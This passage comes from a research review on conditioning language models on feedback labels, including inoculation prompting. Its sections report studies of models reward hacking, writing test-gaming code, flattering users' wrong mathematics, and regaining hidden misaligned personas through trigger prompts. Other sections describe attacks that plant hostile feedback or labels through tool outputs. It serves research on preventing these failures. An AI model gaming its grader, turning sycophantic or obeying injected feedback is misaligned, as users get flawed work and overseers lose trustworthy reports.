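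R²CSL can make the problem worse. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, and another gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. R²CSL targets the highest return in the data, which is 1, so it takes the risky action and averages 0.1. A plain target of 0.9 would have led to the safe action. So the guarantee of improvement can't hold in general when outcomes are random.

#### What carries over to language

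Paster and colleagues name conversation as a random task, but their experiments include no language models, so the rest of this argument is inference. Writing itself is deterministic, since adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text. The randomness comes from the user's reply, the tool's output and the rater's verdict.

Suppose a coding agent can finish a job with a risky command that works half the time and otherwise deletes the user's files, or with a safe procedure that always works. If the logs contain both equally often, a third of the runs labelled "finished" use the risky command. A model conditioned on "finished" will use it a third of the time, because the label doesn't show that the same command deleted files in other runs. Further rounds with fresh feedback would cut this to a fifth and then a ninth, but the model would still delete files during those rounds.

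Reward-based tuning has an advantage here because it raises the average score over all attempts, so failures count against the risky command, especially if deleting files carries a large penalty. Labels could get closer to this by recording an average, as ESPER's do. SteerLM's predicted ratings partly do this, because a model's prediction depends less on a single rater's mood. Havrilla and colleagues also averaged when they labelled a reasoning step by how many of its continuations succeeded.

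### False feedback, and true feedback ignored

Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to use critiques may follow wrong ones too. Direct tests are scarce, and even the casual comments in the FCP experiments were vague rather than deliberately false. Better evidence comes from models that receive false feedback in a prompt.

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the product of a chemical reaction. Training had three stages: imitation of a stronger model, SFT on the model's own correct answers, and DPO. After each stage, they let the model answer and then sent a follow-up message, whether or not the answer was right. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was after each message than after a neutral request to review the answer.

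| Message | After imitation | After SFT on own answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| There may be an issue | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| The answer is wrong | 3.7 | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| An evaluator marked it wrong | 3.2 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Accuracy after neutral review | 28.0% | 38.3% | 41.1% |

When told its answer was wrong, the model lost 11% of its accuracy before DPO and 22% afterwards. Having more correct answers to lose doesn't explain the increase. The model abandoned between 22% and 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. None of the three stages trained it to use feedback, so the result shows that preference optimisation doesn't automatically protect a model against false criticism. It doesn't show whether training on critiques would make a model better or worse at recognising false criticism.

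Models can also fail to use correct feedback. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten attempts at a problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the error, and a filter removed the correct answer from the explanation. On the 2024 AIME competition, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%.

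An automated judge, which agreed with human checkers 96% of the time, examined the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the version and the test, it classed 63% to 100% of these failures as resistance to clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often stuck to one or two options, though trying the others would have worked. Detailed feedback still helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

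Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found no link between resistance and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Making the sampling more random barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped more, but didn't close the gap. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

Resistance also matters in training with a self-teacher, because the student learns almost nothing from a comment that barely changes the self-teacher's predictions. This wastes computation but is less harmful than learning from a false comment.

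Showing a model its own mistake can make it more likely to repeat the mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely small language models were to repeat a failed tool call, such as a request to another program, after the call and its error message appeared in their context. All six models became more likely to write the same call again. When each model wrote its most probable next step, it reproduced the failed call token for token in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the failed call being in the context. The error message slightly raised the chance of a repeat in one test and slightly lowered it in another, where the models repaired programs. SDPO's self-teacher also copied more when its prompt contained the failed attempt, so leaving the attempt out and keeping only the message is a sensible precaution.

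A separate source of judgement can limit the damage from false feedback. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) improves a model by rewriting its instructions in response to comments on each turn of a conversation. The researchers reversed 20%, 40% or 60% of the external verdicts on whether a conversation had succeeded. The comments, which did not depend on those verdicts, partly made up for the false ones. MulFeRL's checker is a stricter safeguard of the same kind.

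### Whoever controls the condition controls the behaviour

Conditional training gives a model a separate policy for every condition in its data, including the bad ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a negative comment makes poor answers more likely, but call this "rarely useful". However, the FCP solves far fewer problems under a negative comment, so an attacker able to insert one could sabotage the model without changing its parameters.

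The risk depends on who can write the condition. If a label consists of ordinary words, a user can type it, and a web page or tool output may contain it. Developers can reserve special tokens for labels and remove them from all outside text. Even then, text that resembles the bad training examples may lead the model to write more like it, as the adversarial prompts did after tagged pretraining. Castillo and colleagues' separate input for labels is a stronger barrier, because the text can't overwrite the label.

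ILF and self-teacher methods need no condition when the model is in use, so an attacker can't set one to get bad answers. The same is true of DPO and reward-based tuning, which also directly make poor answers less likely. The model can still write poor answers, and a prompt may still elicit them, but an attacker has to find that prompt, whereas a conditional model already has a condition that reliably produces them.

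Feedback that arrives during use creates a similar vulnerability. Tayal and colleagues describe adversarial feedback as a way to manipulate the policy, and cite an attack through tool descriptions or outputs that succeeded 96.7% of the time against GPT-4o. They also cite a study in which adaptive attacks defeated all eight defences tested. Both results concern models that read hostile text while working. If a developer later trains on that text as feedback, the manipulation can become permanent. Tayal and colleagues therefore call for ways to verify where feedback came from and how far to trust it.

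### Exploiting a judge's errors

A reward model only estimates what people want, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards answers where the estimate is too high. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022, in experiments that *Better Call Reward* (2026) summarises. As the policy moves away from its starting point, its true quality rises and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that the same gap appears when a developer just picks the highest-scoring of many answers.

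*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) gives examples of such answers after PPO training. Some put high-scoring technical terms into meaningless text, and others were far too long or missed the request. One discussed Caribbean travel at length but didn't give the price comparison with Las Vegas that the user wanted. *Better Call Reward* found the same problem in a legal model, where case citations and Latin phrases can be mistaken for correct reasoning.

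In theory the FCP can have the same problem, because its ideal policy also maximises a reward. If the reviewer wrongly praises an answer, that answer becomes more likely, just as it would under a mistaken reward model.

A single round of conditioning does limit the harm. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies an answer's probability by

$$\frac{p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)} \le \frac{1}{p(c \mid x)}.$$

If 36% of answers earn the label "good", conditioning on that label can make no answer more than about 2.8 times as likely, however badly the raters misjudge it. With a weak KL penalty, even a small mistaken lead in reward can raise an answer's odds enormously. The protection comes from taking a small step, so a developer could get the same protection in reward-based tuning by using a larger $\beta$. It weakens when the condition is a rare, specific comment. If only one answer in a thousand would draw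 the comment, an answer can become up to 1,000 times as likely. Repeated rounds of training also remove the protection, and the FCP's answers became too short in that setting.

The best evidence that text helps comes from training the judge on it. Ye and Benton found that a Qwen3-8B reward model trained on an expert's written comments was harder to exploit than one trained on scores alone. With the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, adding the expert's comments to the prompt generally did no better than an ordinary prompt, which already worked much better than it had for Qwen. They studied only two tasks, so it is unclear how much a strong judge gains from such comments.

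Text may be more useful for finding reward hacking than for preventing it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) raised a model's reward by rewriting its instructions instead of changing its parameters. In environments with flawed reward functions, the rewritten instructions explicitly described how to exploit the flaws. Deleting those lines before use made the model better aligned and kept its legitimate gains.

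The FCP's conditions are readable in the same way, so Luo and colleagues could trace the shrinking answers to praise for being concise. But a reader can see only the words of the condition, not what the model has learned to do in response to them, which is stored in its parameters. The model could learn to respond to a harmless phrase such as "correct and clear" by producing whatever the reviewer tends to overrate.

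## How far the training carries over to new prompts and tasks

Training on labelled text specifies what a model should write for each label in the data, but not for a prompt without a label. The most direct evidence on such prompts comes from *inoculation prompting*, in which developers train a model on bad answers under a prompt that asks for them, then use it with ordinary prompts. The trained model mostly doesn't show the bad behaviour under ordinary prompts, but often does under prompts that resemble the training prompt. Results from reinforcement learning are mixed.

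### A negative label written as an instruction

Suppose each answer in a programming dataset returns the value expected by the one test in its prompt and fails on any other input. Plain SFT on these answers would teach a model to write code that works only on the given test. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to each training prompt telling the model to write such code. They trained with SFT on the unchanged answers and removed the instruction afterwards.

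The instruction is a condition $c$, and training raises $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$, as it did with the "bad" token in Korbak and colleagues' pretraining. Here, the ordinary prompt without the instruction replaces the "good" label, and the data may contain no good answers. In that case the loss does not directly constrain $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so the result depends on how the network generalises.

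There are two reasons to expect the model to cheat less under ordinary prompts. It can lower its loss by learning to cheat only when instructed to. It may also have less to learn, because a model that already cheats when told to needs to change little to predict cheating answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, favour the second explanation.

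Wichers and colleagues' theory covers both. Let $h_0$ be how often the original model cheats under ordinary prompts, $h_c$ how often it cheats under the instruction, and $h^*$ how often the training answers cheat. If a share $k$ of the change learned under the instruction carries over to ordinary prompts, the trained model cheats there at the rate

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_0 + k\,(h^* - h_c).$$

If $h_0 = 5\%$ and $h^* = 90\%$, training without any instruction would raise cheating to 90%. An instruction that already produces 80% cheating leaves 10 points to learn, so with $k = 1$ the model ends at 15%. A weak instruction that produces 30% leaves 60 points to learn, so the model ends at 65%. With $k = 0.5$, the two results fall to 10% and 35%.

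But a small $k$ also weakens useful training. If training on the same answers would normally raise a skill from 20% to 60%, and the instruction doesn't affect that skill, the model reaches only 40% with $k = 0.5$. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was close to 1. When the model was trained on playful, brief answers to prompts that asked for brevity, it kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness blocked the empathy too, because playful replies tend to be empathetic anyway.

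The formula may also explain why Xu and colleagues' chat model got much worse after training only on answers paired with criticism. A criticism is not a request, and Luo and colleagues found that an ordinary instruction-tuned model scored about the same under positive and negative comments. A model trained with such comments would therefore have nearly all of the bad behaviour still to learn. This is only a conjecture, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, but it suggests that the form of a condition matters as well as its content.

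### What the two groups found

Wichers and colleagues tested four tasks. The last column gives the correlation, across candidate prompts, between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour before training and how well it worked as an inoculation.

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the given test | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
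| Agreeing with a user's wrong mathematics | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Harassing replies to Reddit posts | Qwen2-7B | 0.69 |

The main baseline trained on the unmodified prompts and added a safety instruction only when the model was in use. Every inoculation prompt tested on the coding task beat this baseline. Even when all the training answers were cheats, Qwen2-7B solved more problems than before training with two of the four prompts, probably because it still learned Python syntax and instruction following from those answers. On the restaurant reviews, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Four of five prompts reduced harassment compared with the baseline.

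The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong mathematics, but was much less effective when "Behave" was changed to "Respond". The elicitation test is also only a rough guide, since the coding prompts worked even though none of them made Qwen2-7B cheat before training. In that case $h_c$ equals $h_0$ in the formula, so the benefit would have to come from a small $k$.

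In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters, with an instruction to always respond in Spanish. When the trained model was instead asked to be concise, it answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, although it had seen no such answers in training. Without that request, it did so 35% of the time, so even the use of capitals, which they wanted to keep, depended on the prompt.

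Tan and colleagues' more important test was of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with undisclosed security flaws, can start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The standard test asks eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and a judge model scores the answers. Tan and colleagues used inoculation prompting, putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples. This sharply reduced misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular artistic tastes. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation cut the rate of misaligned answers in three models with 6.9 billion parameters from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

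But Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still wrote insecure code under ordinary prompts, even though the general instruction had stopped the behaviour from spreading.

### Is it the meaning of the instruction?

Any fixed training prompt might keep what a model learns from carrying over to other prompts, simply because the training prompt is missing later. To test this, Wichers and colleagues trained with unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#. These worked much worse than instructions to cheat. Tan and colleagues used a stricter control, a prompt worded almost like a successful one but without the mention of subtle errors in the code, and found that it didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

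Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that the concern is still partly justified. Training with an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent, and inoculation can suppress wanted traits in the same way. Rewording the prompt during training sometimes restores the wanted traits, but Riché and Warncke warn that it often strongly weakens the suppression of unwanted ones. This is the trade-off that $k$ describes. The effect size varies between experiments, so a fair test needs a placebo prompt and must measure useful behaviour as well as bad behaviour.

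Suppressing a bad answer also doesn't guarantee that the model will give a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a version of the mathematics task designed to rule out shortcuts, and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are evil" could still make their inoculated insecure-code models misaligned. Prompts that don't ask for malice could also do this to some degree, including "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code".

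*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same with the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not become misaligned under that prompt, so the inoculated model was not just following instructions. Its training had linked the misaligned behaviour to something broader than the exact sentence used in training.

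In Dubiński and colleagues' most extreme case, the training data contained 90 examples that matched Hitler's biography, all answered in the same unusual format, among 3,000 harmless ones. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and excluded one because the inoculation failed. The other nine almost never gave the name without a system prompt, but gave it nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt. In many cases, they also gave it with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". When the models were inoculated with a different prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the name, so these results may not be typical.

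The opposite instruction can work as a trigger because it shares words and a topic with the original. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found that negated prompts often brought bad behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that comparing the network's hidden states for a prompt and the training prompt predicts the prompt's effect better than comparing their text alone. This comparison could help developers choose which prompts to test.

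Models also learn to tie a behavior to features of the prompt that nobody wrote as labels. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of normal questions, but to 22.3% when the researchers asked for the answer as a Python string. The training was plain SFT, and the coding format acted as the label. Later training can weaken such a link considerably. When a model first trained only on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, its rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt fell to about 0.4%.

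Newer models show the same split between ordinary and related prompts. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) measured how often three of these models wrote cheating code for new problems. They also trained their inoculated models on good answers under other prompts.

| Model and prompt | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation, ordinary prompts | 96.3% | 98.5% | 87.1% |
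| Inoculated, ordinary prompts | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Original model, told to cheat | 31.5% | 96.9% | 40.1% |
| Inoculated, told to cheat | 75.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

The separation under ordinary prompts is impressive, but the instruction doesn't fully explain it. The training also included good answers under other prompts, which makes it nearly the same as conditional behaviour cloning, where the data contains both conditions. Two of the models also became about twice as likely to cheat when asked. Gemma did not, but it already cheated almost every time.

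### Confining the behaviour to its condition

A behaviour learned under one system prompt tends to spread less to other prompts when that system prompt is further from the model's default. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours under 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured the distance between the network's internal response to each prompt and its response to the default prompt. The correlation between greater distance and less spread averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

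"You are a helpful assistant" was a poor boundary. Qwen3-4B learned reward hacking under that prompt, and then did it in 69.0% of cases under the same prompt and 69.5% under others. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the model's answers under the default prompt $s_0$:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big].$$

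This constrains the model's behavior under ordinary prompts, which conditional training does not do. Reward hacking under other prompts fell to 10.7%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 74.2%. But earlier training can undermine this separation. When a model had already learned reward hacking under the default prompt, teaching it again under another prompt left hardly any difference in reward hacking between prompts.

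Africa and Holmes tried to make the condition impossible to meet. They added a new token to the vocabulary, trained only its representation to stand for the bad behaviour, used it as the inoculation prompt, and removed it before release. After this training on reckless sports advice, Qwen gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time when given the English instruction, compared with 32% after ordinary inoculation. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. An attacker with access to the model's parameters could also find strings of text that revived much of the bad sports advice in Gemma and some of it in OLMo. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

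### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

Both papers from October 2025 tested only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers under the inoculation prompt, so the prompt can make cheating more common during training. Whether inoculation works in that setting depends partly on whether the goal is to prevent the cheating itself or the wider misalignment that may follow.

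There is better evidence that inoculation reduces wider misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic found a 75% to 90% reduction in its own reinforcement learning. According to Africa and Holmes, the company has since used the method in training Claude models, including Opus 4.6. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with GRPO on Llama 3.3 70B, using programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and several loopholes. The models learned to cheat nearly every time, but those that had been inoculated scored about as well on tests of misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. However, the paper cites another replication, from the UK AI Security Institute, that found no measurable benefit.

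The message had to be in the training prompt. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

Results on cheating itself conflict. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the training instruction and almost never without it. Zhao and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader the model could fool. The table gives the percentages.

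| Training | Cheating, default prompt | Cheating, prompt forbidding it | Accuracy, programmer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |
| GRPO | 41.8 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| GRPO with inoculation | 23.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| GRPO with the usual KL penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.7 |
| GRPO with a penalty under the default prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.2 |

In this experiment, inoculation only partly reduced cheating, the rates varied widely between runs, and most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. Both KL penalties eliminated cheating under these two prompts. The penalty tied to the default prompt kept more of the accuracy, but the difference between the two penalties was within the variation between runs.

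General instructions may suit reinforcement learning better than SFT. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that Anthropic's general prompts worked in on-policy training, while the best prompts for SFT named the exact form of cheating. A likely reason is that on-policy answers are sampled under the prompt, so they are already probable under it. SFT answers that come from elsewhere may cheat in ways that a general instruction doesn't predict, which leaves more for the model to learn.

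### Fresh answers, the objective and forgetting

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether the source of the answers matters, using SFT under an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia questions. They trained GPT-4.1 either on wrong answers it had written itself or on Qwen3-32B's answers to the same questions. When they restored the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight open questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% of the time after training on Qwen's. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under a harmless variant of the prompt or under one with the opposite meaning.

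The loss was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the answers. However, Qwen3-32B gained no such protection in a similar experiment. The answers also came from the starting model in a single batch, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the model as it is updated.

Including the reasoning behind the answers also reduced misalignment. Under the restored prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 6.3% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers alone, and 3.1% of the time when the training text included that model's reasoning. The reasoning often includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, which may make the behaviour seem less malicious. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also used reasoning throughout, so the reinforcement objective may not be the only cause of its good results.

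Fresh answers also reduced the forgetting caused by SFT in experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues. Those experiments used no quality labels, so they are relevant to conditioned training only because both methods use the SFT loss and involve a choice between old and fresh answers.

There is less direct evidence on forgetting in conditioned models. Tan and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code with and without inoculation. Both versions did about equally well on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, though somewhat worse than the original model. Wichers and colleagues applied inoculation to data with no bad behaviour and saw no significant loss on the trained tasks, but the Reddit model became worse at following instructions. OpenChat's exam scores and SDPO's small losses on unrelated tests are also encouraging, but neither result isolates the effect of training with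 a label.
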